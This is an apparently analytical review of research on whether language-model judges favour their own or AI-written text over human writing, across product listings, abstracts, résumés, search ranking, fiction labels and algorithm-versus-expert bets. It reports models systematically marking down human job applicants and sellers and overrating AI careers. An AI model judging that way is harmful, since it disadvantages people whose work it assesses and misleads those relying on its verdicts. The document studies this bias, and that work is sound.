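Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to reduce self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B by changing its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. While the model compared its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5, they added a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its activations. They built one vector from the average difference between activations in unbiased and biased verdicts, and found another by optimisation. Three other models decided by majority which summary was better.

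Adding a reminder about self-preference to the prompt corrected none of the unjustified verdicts. The table compares the steering vectors with fine-tuning on examples of good and bad verdicts. The steering results are for judges that were not told who had written the summaries.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself corrected | Justified votes for itself overturned | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 overturned |
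|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering, average difference | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised | 97% | 47% | 50% |

The average-difference vector removed nearly all the unjustified votes, but it also removed most of the justified ones. It seems mainly to have pushed the judge towards GPT-3.5's summary, regardless of which summary was better. Optimised steering made about half of the previously correct verdicts wrong. Fine-tuning corrected fewer mistakes but made far fewer correct verdicts wrong, so it looks like the best of the three remedies.

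These vectors came from biased and unbiased verdicts, so they do not show whether the bias depends on recognition. Other researchers have found a vector for authorship itself, and *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes how adding it makes a Llama 3 model claim or disown text. G. and Lindsey report that perplexity was a poor predictor of which texts that model would claim, which is further evidence that recognition is more than familiarity. Checking whether the authorship vector also changes verdicts on quality would directly test the recognition account.

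### Which authors would benefit

If a model favours its own text because it recognises the text as its own, it would favour itself over all other authors, including other AI systems. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar preference for names. GPT, Gemini and Claude each linked their own name with positive words more than they did their rivals' names. The effect disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through its programming interface, possibly because the model had no information there about which model it was. If AI systems favour themselves in this way, the bias would put other AI systems at the same disadvantage as people.

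If familiarity is the cause, a judge would favour any author whose text it finds predictable, not only itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. In *Play Favorites*, GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own families, although Llama and Mistral judges did not. Where most models write alike, a judge could favour many more of them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined the choices in *AI-AI Bias* and found that the models shared a preference for AI-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

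A preference that depends on familiarity would fail the breadth test even if it covered most current AI systems. It would disadvantage an AI with an unusual style and benefit a person who writes the way the judge does. The benefit to such people is still a prediction, because Wataoka and colleagues compared only answers by models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) notes that familiarity cannot explain why scores change when researchers alter only the stated author of a text. But to show loyalty to AI in general, a judge would have to favour AI text that it finds hard to predict over equally good human text that it finds easy to predict.

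## When models choose between human and AI writing

A general preference for AI writing would disadvantage people more widely than self-preference does, because text from any AI system could benefit. Laurito and colleagues tested for this preference in *AI-AI Bias* (first released in 2024, published in final form in 2025) by having models choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by a model.

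### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues based their design on a hiring discrimination experiment in which researchers sent Swedish employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. Any difference in how employers treated the applications had to come from the name. Laurito and colleagues varied the prose instead of the name, and told the choosing model nothing about who wrote each text.

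The study used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the AI texts and also chose between human and AI versions. For the products, GPT-4 reduced each human listing to its bare features, and the models wrote new descriptions from those features and the product's title. For the papers, the models wrote a new abstract from the rest of the text, with a word limit because their abstracts would otherwise have been two to three times as long as the human ones. For the films, the human text was a plot summary from Wikipedia, while the models received only the title and year, so the human and AI summaries could differ in content as well as style.

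The choosing model had to recommend one of two items, although both texts described the same item. It was not asked which text was better written. In the 2024 version of *AI-AI Bias*, the product prompt described a client who wanted a decision even if the products were "more or less functionally identical". For papers, the model picked the one that better suited a literature review, and for films, the one to buy. Each pair appeared twice, with the order swapped.

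Models might still choose AI text because it describes the item better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues recruited 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, to make the same choices without knowing which descriptions were written by AI. They define bias as the difference between how often models and people chose the item with the AI description.

| Items and writer of the AI text | Human raters chose AI text | Models chose AI text | Difference |
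|---|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 points |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 points |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 points |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 points |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 point |

In the 2024 version, which did not include films, Laurito and colleagues found discrimination in the models' choices between product descriptions but called the result for papers inconclusive. Human raters mostly preferred the human product descriptions, so the models were responding to something that people did not see as a sign of a better product. For papers, the raters leaned towards GPT-4's abstracts, as the models did, and those abstracts may simply have been better. An abstract's style is also some evidence about the paper, since the same people usually write both, whereas the style of a shop's description is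 little evidence about the product.

The final version drops this distinction and finds strong evidence of bias in the experiments taken together. The earlier reading is more convincing, because the tastes of six raters could explain a difference of 12 or 17 points but much less easily one of 53.

Exaggeration does not explain the result for products either. The first prompt asked for descriptions that would attract buyers, and the descriptions tended to oversell. Laurito and colleagues tried a second prompt without that request, and GPT-4 still chose its own descriptions in 87% of pairs, compared with 88% before.

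### How far to trust the comparison

The human baseline is the weakest part of the study. The raters were research assistants, not shoppers, and they could say they had no preference, while the models had to choose. For GPT-3.5's abstracts in the 2024 version, the raters chose the AI text 114 times, the human text 100 times and neither 35 times. Laurito and colleagues reported this as 46% for the AI text. Leaving out the 35 cases with no preference gives 53%, which is fairer to compare with the models' results because those exclude unclear answers.

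Some models also strongly favoured the first option. When GPT-4 had written the AI text, Llama 3.1 chose the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Swapping the order keeps this bias from favouring either author, but the bias still pulls the result towards 50%. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first item in 80% of cases and chooses the AI text in 90% of the rest. Overall, it would choose the AI text only 58% of the time (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%).

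*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* measured how much models favour the first option they are shown, using the 27 runs where the records allow it. In the median run, order alone decided about 40% of the items. Llama 3.1 chose its own product descriptions in 63% of all trials, but in 83% once the items decided by order were removed. The lean to the first option therefore makes the preference look weaker than it is.

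The reanalysis also found that any extra preference models had for their own text was small. On products, models chose the AI description 78.8% of the time when they had written it themselves and 77.5% when another model had. Across all three kinds of item, the extra preference for their own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The reanalysis would almost certainly have detected an extra preference of 5 points, but it could have missed one of 2 or 3. The author runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the calculations use public data and reproduce the published percentages.

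The preference also crossed company lines. All five models, from four developers, chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time.

### Newer models

These models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments on the leading models of 2026. The closest study, *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested nine small models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, on summaries of 562 news and how-to articles. The human summaries were 95 to 105 words long, and the models were told to write about 100 words, so length should have made little difference. A choice counted only if the judge made it again when the order of the summaries was swapped.

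Each of the nine judges rarely chose the human summary. They often preferred the AI summary even when it came from a Gemma model with only 1 billion parameters, which makes better writing a less likely explanation. However, no human raters compared the summaries, so the size of any bias is unknown.

For most judges, the preference weakened as the AI summary came closer to the human wording. Some of the closest summaries came from models that had rephrased the human text while keeping its long phrases. With these, the judges mostly had no consistent preference and chose based on the order in which the summaries appeared. If the judges could still tell who the author was, a preference for AI authors should have survived the change in wording. But a summary that keeps most of the human phrases may show no sign of an AI author, and a judge has little basis for choosing between two similar texts.

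*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for fiction. People and a judge model scored stories on 11 dimensions of creativity without knowing who had written them. The judge's scores favoured the AI stories and differed substantially from the human scores. It gave every AI story a perfect score for originality, even though the stories came from different models. The judge was poor at assessing originality because it could not rank the AI stories against one another, so its preference for them over human stories is weak evidence of their quality.

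### Style or identity

The hiring research that inspired *AI-AI Bias* changed applicants' names, which indicate identity more directly than writing style does. In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the models may have reacted to surface regularities in the prose rather than to AI authorship. Yu added that the human texts may have been less polished, especially those by amateurs.

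Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that shops often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. They conceded more on identity, which they called a useful way to frame the experiments. They accepted another description, in which AI style creates a halo effect that makes the item itself seem better. They argued that this would still be a mistake, because the style of an advertisement is poor evidence about the product, and that the same people would lose out.

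Both sides are right about different questions. For a seller whose listing is rejected, the effect is the same whether the model rejected it for its style or because a human wrote it. But whether the result counts as loyalty to AI remains open, because the text written by AI was always in an AI style too.

Laurito and colleagues also raise the possibility that models mark down signs of a writer's class, nationality or ethnic background, which human prose sometimes carries and AI prose mostly lacks. The apparent bias against humans would then partly be a familiar prejudice against certain groups of people. Researchers could test this by checking whether the preference for AI text is stronger against some human authors than others. The published results do not show whether it is.

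### Résumés

Employers already use models to screen applicants, and applicants use them to write their applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favour their own writing when they screen applicants. They took 2,245 résumés from 24 occupations, which job seekers had written before AI writing tools became common. They removed the short summary in which each candidate describes themselves, and had nine models each write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then saw only its own summary and the human one, in random order, and picked the stronger candidate.

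Xu and colleagues measure bias as the share of pairs in which a model picks its own summary minus the share in which it picks the other. A bias of 82% means the model picks its own in 91% of pairs. Before controls, eight of the nine models had a bias between 26% and 98%.

The main control for quality is a statistical regression, which estimates the bias that remains after accounting for other differences between the texts, such as length, tone, grammar and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. Six of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, still had a bias of 67% to 82%. The smaller Mistral 7B had 28%, Llama 3.2 3B had about 12%, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama had none.

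The regression doesn't account for how much useful information each summary contains. In one example from Xu and colleagues, the candidate's own summary mentions a friendly attitude and skill with network problems. GPT-4-turbo's version mentions a university degree, two languages and high customer-satisfaction ratings, all from elsewhere in the résumé. A judge that sees only the summaries has good reason to prefer the second.

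Xu and colleagues largely removed this problem in a further experiment by asking the models to improve the wording of the human summary without adding or removing information. By their regression estimates, GPT-4o's bias fell from 82% to 49%, Llama 3.3 70B's from 79% to 69% and DeepSeek-V3's from 72% to 64%. A large preference remained even though both versions should have contained the same facts. Clearer wording could justify some of it, but wording is a weak reason to call one candidate stronger than another, especially when both summaries describe the same person.

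Xu and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare the original summaries without telling them who had written each one. Three people judged each pairing of authors. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summary even where the human raters thought the human-written one was better. Three raters per pairing is very few, but this result does not depend on choosing the right features for a regression.

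The bias against other models' summaries was much smaller, and judges sometimes preferred another model's summaries to their own. The table gives the estimates, after statistical controls, for summaries that the models wrote from the full résumé. A negative number means the judge preferred the other author.

| Judge | Against human text | Against GPT-4o | Against DeepSeek-V3 | Against Llama 3.3 70B |
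|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | – | −18% | 5% (not significant) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 12% | – | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% | −3% (not significant) | 2% (not significant) | – |

GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and only DeepSeek favoured itself over both rivals. When the models merely reworded the human summaries, all three judges, including GPT-4o, ranked GPT-4o's versions below the others. The models seem to share a preference, as in the experiments by Laurito and colleagues, with some added self-preference in DeepSeek's case. If the judges favoured only themselves, they should have treated rival models much as they treated people.

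#### Shortlists in 24 occupations

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists. In each run, a judge saw two summaries for each of five candidates, one written by a human and one by the judge itself, and chose four of the ten for interview. An unbiased judge would have picked two of each kind on average. Xu and colleagues ran the simulation 30 times for each of the 24 occupations, with three different judges.

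On average across the judges, the AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and car repair. Elsewhere Xu and colleagues use "more likely" for differences in percentage points, so these figures could be either relative increases or percentage-point differences.

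The simulation probably overstates the effect on real applicants. Employers' systems usually also receive the applicant's work history and education, which would be the same whoever wrote the summary. The simulation also assumes that every applicant with an AI-written résumé used the employer's model. The comparisons between models suggest that using the same model matters less than Xu and colleagues imply, since an applicant to a firm that screens with GPT-4o might do even better with DeepSeek.

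#### Two remedies

The simpler remedy was to tell the judge not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. This cut Llama's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61% and DeepSeek's from 72% to 60%. Xu and colleagues chose this instruction to stop models from using their recognition of their own text. But it also told models to focus on the quality of the content, which could have helped even a judge that did not recognise its own text. A similar reminder did not help in the experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, so employers cannot rely on such instructions.

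The other remedy was a majority vote among the judge and two small Llama models with little or no self-preference. It lowered the bias to between 23% and 30% for all three judges. Much of this improvement may be worth little, because random votes would also lower the bias. If the two small models voted at random, they would disagree half the time, leaving the decision to the large judge, and agree half the time, deciding the result themselves. If the large judge picks its own summary with probability *p*, the panel would pick it with probability 0.5*p* + 0.25, which halves the bias from 2*p* − 1 to *p* − 0.5. Random votes would also halve the judge's advantage over chance at finding the better candidate. Xu and colleagues report how much the bias fell but not how well the panel chose. Larger judges from different developers would choose better, but they would not remove the bias if they all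 favour AI text.

### Search and ranking

Search systems also choose between human and AI writing when both answer a query. Many use a neural retriever, a model that turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how well their lists match the query's. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) reported that such systems rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, which they called source bias.

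Researchers have disagreed about the cause. Dai and colleagues suggested that AI text is easier to match to a query because its meaning is more focused and less noisy. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Perplexity Trap*, argued that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity, an explanation similar to the familiarity account of self-preference. Later experiments suggest that the bias comes from how developers train retrievers.

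Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, compared retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with passages that people have marked as relevant. They mixed human passages with AI rewrites and counted how often a relevant passage of each kind ranked first. On scientific claims, before this training, the retriever Contriever ranked the human version first for 27.7% of queries and the AI version first for 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. The preference reversed in the same way on general questions.

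Retrievers without this training had no consistent preference. Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity using the trained retrievers themselves, and found that it was barely better than chance at predicting which passages were relevant. This weakens the perplexity explanation, at least for search.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text on almost every collection. Results for the other eight were mixed, and one of them, a general-purpose retriever called BCE, favoured human text on most of the collections.

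Their explanation is that the training passages people had marked as relevant were, on average, more predictable than the rest and used slightly more specific vocabulary. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same ways. A retriever that learns to treat these features as signs of relevance will therefore favour AI text, even if its training data contains none. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, correlated only very weakly with the retrievers' scores (−0.02 to −0.03), so it is probably one sign of a broader difference in style. Huang and colleagues reduced the bias by balancing these features in the training examples, and by removing the corresponding component from the retriever's embeddings after training.

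This is clearly a preference for AI text without any loyalty to AI. The labels in the training data marked which passages answered a query, not who had written them. Chatbots could have acquired their preference in a similar way, since developers train them partly on human ratings of answers. But nobody has tested this in the experiments on products or résumés, and the human raters of product descriptions preferred those written by humans.

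A judge model does not always favour AI text when it assesses relevance. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro rated 4,000 query-passage pairs, first with the original passages and then with rewrites by Gemini 1.5 Flash. The rewrites received slightly more low ratings than the originals. The judge rated one passage at a time, which may hide a small preference that a direct comparison would reveal. It could also check each passage against a query, whereas the judges of product descriptions could assess only the presentation.

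The same judge strongly favoured rankings that other AI systems had produced. The researchers built an ideal ranking from human relevance labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.89 under the human labels, and a ranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.75. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged relevance instead, the scores were 0.86 and 0.95. This probably happened because the two Gemini models judge relevance in similar ways and make the same mistakes. AI prose was not the reason, since both rankings contained ordinary web passages. A developer who relied on this judge would wrongly conclude that AI rankers outperform human assessors.

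### Quality and breadth

In some settings, better quality does not explain why models prefer AI text. The evidence is best for product descriptions, where people preferred the human versions, and fairly good for résumés, where models still had a large preference for AI versions that contained the same facts. The evidence from search is also good, because training changed which of two equivalent passages a retriever ranked higher. For papers and films, the AI text may have been better.

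AI-text preference comes closer to group loyalty than self-preference does because it extends to text by competitors' models, which the judge model sometimes prefers to its own. But there is no evidence that this preference is independent of writing style, so it does not pass the test for group loyalty.

The judges in these experiments were not told who wrote each text. In *The human-authorship halo*, adding author labels to literary passages shifted the models' preferences towards the text labelled as human.

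## What changes when models are told who the author is

In *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, revised September 2026), every model favoured a text less once told that an AI wrote it. If the models that preferred AI-written text sided with AI systems as a group, they should have favoured it more.

### One story in thirty styles

Haverals and Martin needed human and AI texts that told the same story. They used *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells one story 99 times in different ways. In the story, a man argues with another passenger on a bus and later gets a friend's advice about his clothes. They chose 30 of these exercises in Barbara Wright's English translation, including a sonnet, a Cockney version and a science-fiction version. For the AI texts, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version and a short instruction, such as to retell it as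 science fiction. They used whatever it wrote, removing only introductory remarks.

The judges were 556 people and 13 models from eight companies. Each read a description of the style and chose the version that matched it better. The versions had no authors' names in some judgments, true labels ("Human-written, by Queneau" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4") in others, and the same labels swapped in the rest.

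| Labels | Models chose GPT-4's text | People chose GPT-4's text |
|---|---|---|
| None (*b*) | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| True (*t*) | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped (*s*) | 64.1% | 61.5% |
| Label effect (*t* − *s*) | −34.3 points | −13.7 points |

The difference *t* − *s* was negative for all 13 models, whereas loyalty to AI would have made it positive. The weakest effect, in Llama 4 Maverick, was larger than the average effect in people. The human figure comes from an unusual group, since nearly all the participants had a university degree and most read every day. People can also skip a label, while a model processes every word of its prompt. But the participants did use the labels, taking about 90 seconds when they saw authors' names and 116 seconds when they did not.

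A judge might choose a text labelled as Queneau's because he is famous, not because he is human. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on models with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with labels that favoured the machine, "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human". The effect was of comparable size both times, so neither Queneau's fame nor the contrast between "written" and "generated" in the original labels can explain much of it.

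GPT-4's prose might also have been unusually easy to mark down. In a second study, 14 models, including GPT-4, each wrote all 30 exercises and compared every model's versions with Queneau's. They chose the AI text in 54.5% of comparisons without labels, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. Labelling the AI text as human instead of AI therefore raised its share by 25.8 points. The effect varied widely among the 196 combinations of judge and writer, and a few favoured the AI label, by at most 6.7 points. With 30 stories per combination, that is a net change of two stories, which could easily be chance.

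The labels were less decisive than the averages suggest. When the researchers swapped them in this second study, the judge changed its choice of text in 32.5% of pairs. Since the net shift was 25.8 points, about 29% of pairs must have switched towards the human label and about 3% towards the AI label. In the other two thirds, the judge chose the same text whoever the stated author was.

Every labelled pair had one human and one AI label, so the results cannot show whether the models marked AI authors down or marked human authors up. Brewer's distinction between derogation and favouritism applies here too, with humans as the favoured group. Labelling only one text in each pair would help to tell these apart.

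### Why the label changes the verdict

The models also gave short reasons for their choices, and these often changed with the label. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary, such as "astrohelicoptering", when the text was labelled human, but called it excessive when the text was labelled AI. Haverals and Martin had three models code 5,846 pairs of such reasons, after checking the coding scheme with two human coders. When a judge discussed word choice under both sets of labels, its argument switched to favouring the other text in 31% of cases, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity.

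The judges wrote their reasons after choosing, so they may be justifications rather than causes. Still, the difference between word choice and clarity suggests that a label has most influence where the text leaves room for interpretation. Queneau's experiments are often hard to follow, and a judge can notice that under any label, but whether a spelling makes Cockney speech authentic or overdone is much more a matter of judgement.

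In the lipogram exercise, the writer must avoid the letter *e*, a rule that anyone can check. Wright's translation follows it, while GPT-4's version uses the letter nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with true labels and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as Queneau's. People chose it less often when it had Queneau's label (6 of 33, down from 12 of 31), although with so few people the drop could be chance.

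The models excused a broken rule when they took the writer to be human, but this may be a less serious failure of judgement than it looks. Many models are poor at spotting individual letters because they read text as tokens, and some of the judges even praised GPT-4's version for leaving out the *e*. A judge that cannot check the rule has more reason to rely on the author's name, just as an editor who can't read Greek might trust a professor's translation over a student's.

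Haverals and Martin attribute the effect to training. Developers reward models for answers that people prefer, which could teach the models to defer to humans in general. The training data may also include many texts in which AI writing appears next to criticism of it. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. Comparing a model before and after training on human ratings would show how much that training contributes.

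If deference to human authors comes from training, it could weaken when developers change their methods, even if nobody intends it to. The evidence is also narrow, because all the human texts came from one book, the judges assessed style, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. A newer model may have been trained on more praise of AI fiction, and a model judging legal contracts may never have learned to prefer a human author.

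### Readers of fiction

People's ratings also depend on both the text and who they think wrote it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (August 2026) reported on an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University. They recruited 1,682 people to rate short stories by humans and AI, with author labels that were sometimes false. The AI stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. Readers liked the AI stories most when they believed a person had written them.

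In the first experiment in the preprint *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults each read one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. Readers rated the AI fiction higher, but they also rated any story higher when they believed a person had written it. The finding about labels is more secure because it compares ratings of the same stories under different labels, whereas the preference for AI fiction depends on just six stories and might change if better or worse ones were chosen.

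Earlier research found a similar penalty for the AI label. In the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), readers rated stories labelled as AI poorly, whoever had written them, although ChatGPT's stories were nearly as good as the human ones. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people find the same creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they believe AI helped produce it, so better AI fiction has apparently not removed the penalty.

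Readers who apply this penalty aren't necessarily making a mistake. They may value a story partly because another person lived through something and chose to write about it, just as a handmade gift can mean more than an identical one from a shop. But that reason applies to enjoyment. The judges of Queneau's exercises had a narrower question to answer, and whether a poem is a sonnet, for example, doesn't depend on who wrote it.

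### Trust in experts and bets on algorithms

Many people expect humans to write better fiction than AI, so fiction may be a poor guide to how models treat AI elsewhere. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested models for algorithm aversion on practical tasks such as diagnosing heart disease. Algorithm aversion, which psychologists have often found in people, is a tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm performs better.

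In mid-2024, researchers first asked eight models to rate from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, such as flying a plane or recommending music. Every model gave the human a higher average rating. The gap was about 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 31 for Llama 3 70B, and five of the eight models favoured the human on all 27 tasks.

Bo and colleagues also varied the name of the machine. Calling it an "expert algorithm" narrowed the gap, but "LLM agent" widened it. Of the names in the prompts, "LLM agent" comes closest to describing the models themselves, which are large language models (LLMs). If models felt kinship with other AI systems, this name should have raised their trust.

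In the second experiment, the models bet a hypothetical $100 on whether a human or an algorithm would predict the next case correctly. For each of six tasks, the prompt listed ten past cases with both predictions and the outcome. One predictor was right about 90% of the time and the other about 50%. The human was the better predictor in half of the prompts and the algorithm in the other half.

An ideal judge would have bet on the algorithm half the time. The eight models did so in 69.9% of bets about students' performance and 69.6% of bets about reoffending. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they bet on the algorithm in 52.8% of cases, bet on the cardiologist in 34.6%, and made no choice in the rest. When Bo and colleagues replaced the human with a second algorithm on two of the tasks, the models overall had no consistent preference between the algorithms. The bias therefore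 came from the contrast between human and algorithm, not from the layout of the prompt.

The models made far more mistakes when the human was the better predictor. The percentages below are for a typical task, calculated from the regression coefficients that Bo and colleagues report. The 2026 rows come from a repeat of the experiment with six newer models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each of the same companies.

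| Models | Bet correctly when the human was better | Bet correctly when the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, mid-2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, mid-2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 did worse than chance when the human was better. By January 2026 the bias towards the algorithm had nearly disappeared. The newer models still favoured the algorithm slightly, but the evidence for this is borderline (*p* = 0.06).

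The trust ratings also changed. Averaged over all tasks, the gap between human and algorithm was now close to zero, and it was statistically significant only for GPT-5, which favoured the algorithm. But all six models gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than the human, though they still tended to prefer human experts for subjective tasks. The 2024 contradiction, in which models said they trusted humans more but then bet on the algorithm, is therefore out of date.

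Even the bets of 2024 are weak evidence of loyalty. On many prediction tasks algorithms do outperform experts, and a model that has learned this may start out expecting the algorithm to win. Suppose it expects the algorithm to be right 80% of the time and the human 60%, and then sees the human get nine cases right out of ten and the algorithm five. If it gives its expectations the same weight as *n* earlier cases, it should still bet on the algorithm when

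0.8*n* + 5 > 0.6*n* + 9,

which means when *n* is more than 20. That is a stubborn judge, since it gives its expectations twice the weight of the evidence in front of it, but it doesn't need to care who wins.

The improvement in newer models also fits this explanation. A model that struggles to count correct predictions has little to rely on except the names, and it will rely on them less as it gets better at counting. Loyalty would not fade in this way, because a loyal model would bet on the algorithm even after recognising that the human was better.

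### Advice and action

Bo and colleagues describe the ratings as stated preferences and the bets as revealed ones, economists' terms for what people say they want and what they choose. People's stated and revealed preferences often differ, as when home buyers ask for a large plot of land and then buy a smaller one. Economists usually trust the purchase more, because the buyer has to pay for it.

The case for trusting a model's bets over its ratings is weaker, because the $100 was imaginary and the model could not lose anything. The models also saw the predictors' records before betting but not before rating, so the contradiction in 2024 could have come from the records rather than from a difference between what models say and what they do. A fairer comparison would include ratings given after seeing the records and bets made without seeing them.

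Whether a model's stated trust in people and machines matters more than its choices depends on what the model is for. If a manager asks a chatbot whether to replace staff with software, the trust it states can directly affect those jobs. An agent that decides whether to send a scan to a radiologist or a diagnostic program affects the patient through its choice, whatever it would say in a survey. Tests of agents should therefore reproduce the decisions they will make, with the same information.

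Even in a realistic choice, a model might bet on the algorithm because of loyalty, a belief about accuracy or bad arithmetic. Comparing its choices across tasks helps to separate these causes. A model loyal to AI should favour the AI label in every task, whereas one that treats the label as information should favour whichever label it associates with better performance on that task.

The results look more like the second pattern. Models favoured the human label for literary style, and the newer ones still preferred human experts for subjective tasks. They leaned towards the machine for predicting outcomes. In the experiment by Soffer and colleagues, where answers could be right or wrong, an "AI assistant" label also made a majority slightly more persuasive. No model judged the whole range of tasks under the same conditions, so the comparison is rough. But any account based on a general loyalty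 to AI would have to explain why the preference reverses for literature.

### Style and label together

A judge can respond differently to AI prose than to being told that the author is an AI. The second study by Haverals and Martin covers all four combinations of writer and label. Each percentage in the table is how often the 14 models chose that text over one with the other kind of writer and the other label. The figures for Queneau are 100% minus the AI text's share in the same comparisons.

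| | Labelled AI | Labelled human |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an AI | 39.9% | 65.7% |
| Written by Queneau | 34.3% | 60.1% |

When both texts had the same label, the AI text did 5.6 points better than Queneau's. Labelling a text as human-written improved its result by 25.8 points. These models therefore slightly preferred AI writing but had a much stronger preference for human authors, and AI prose labelled as human-written did best.

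True labels might change fewer choices where the preference for AI prose is stronger. In both studies by Haverals and Martin, they roughly halved the odds that a model would choose the AI text. GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions over human ones in 89% of pairs, or odds of about 8 to 1. If true labels halved those odds to 4 to 1, GPT-4 would still choose its own in 80% of pairs, so honest labelling would do little to help a human seller.

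False labels could do more damage. Some employers and teachers use AI detectors, which sometimes flag work that a person wrote. If a judge model's input includes the flag, that person is in the worst position in the table, with human prose and an AI label, while an applicant who uses AI and hides it is in the best position.

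## Whether models overrate AI, and how they weigh AI against human lives

A model can favour AI even when it isn't judging writing. It might praise AI as a field, for example by telling students to study machine learning. It might also value the welfare or survival of AI systems above that of people. Neither view requires the other. An engineer, for example, can think AI is an excellent career without caring about a chatbot's welfare.

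### AI as a career, a degree and an investment

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested whether models rate AI as a field too highly. They first asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, for 100 top-five lists, such as the best investment sectors "right now". AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in nearly every list about what to study or what startup to found, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments.

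Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI should appear in such lists. They also cite research suggesting that words like "best" and "now" make models recommend AI more often.

Models' salary estimates can be checked against actual salaries. The researchers took 2,004 jobs from US Department of Labor files, half with AI-related titles, and matched the two halves on occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. The models' estimates were 11.0% too high for the AI jobs and 3.5% too high for the others, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. All 11 models overestimated salaries more for the AI jobs than for the others.

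In 495 matched pairs, the researchers then swapped only the job titles. An AI-related title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. In the data, the AI jobs paid only 2.7% more than their matches, so the models overestimated the relative pay of AI jobs by about 7% (1.102 / 1.027 = 1.073).

The comparison has a weakness, because the pay in these files is the prevailing wage, which US employers must report when they apply to hire certain foreign workers. This going rate usually depends on occupation, area and skill level, not job title. Jobs matched on these features would have similar prevailing wages even if employers really paid AI engineers 10% more. The title clearly changes the estimate, but it is uncertain how much of that change is a mistake.

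The evidence from education has a better benchmark, because the researchers compared the models' estimates with the number of degrees and other credentials that US programs actually awarded. They matched AI programs with programs in related fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. Relative to the actual numbers, the estimates were about 28% higher for AI programs than for the matched programs. If a model correctly estimated 9 degrees for a computing program, it would typically estimate about 12 for an AI program that had also awarded 9.

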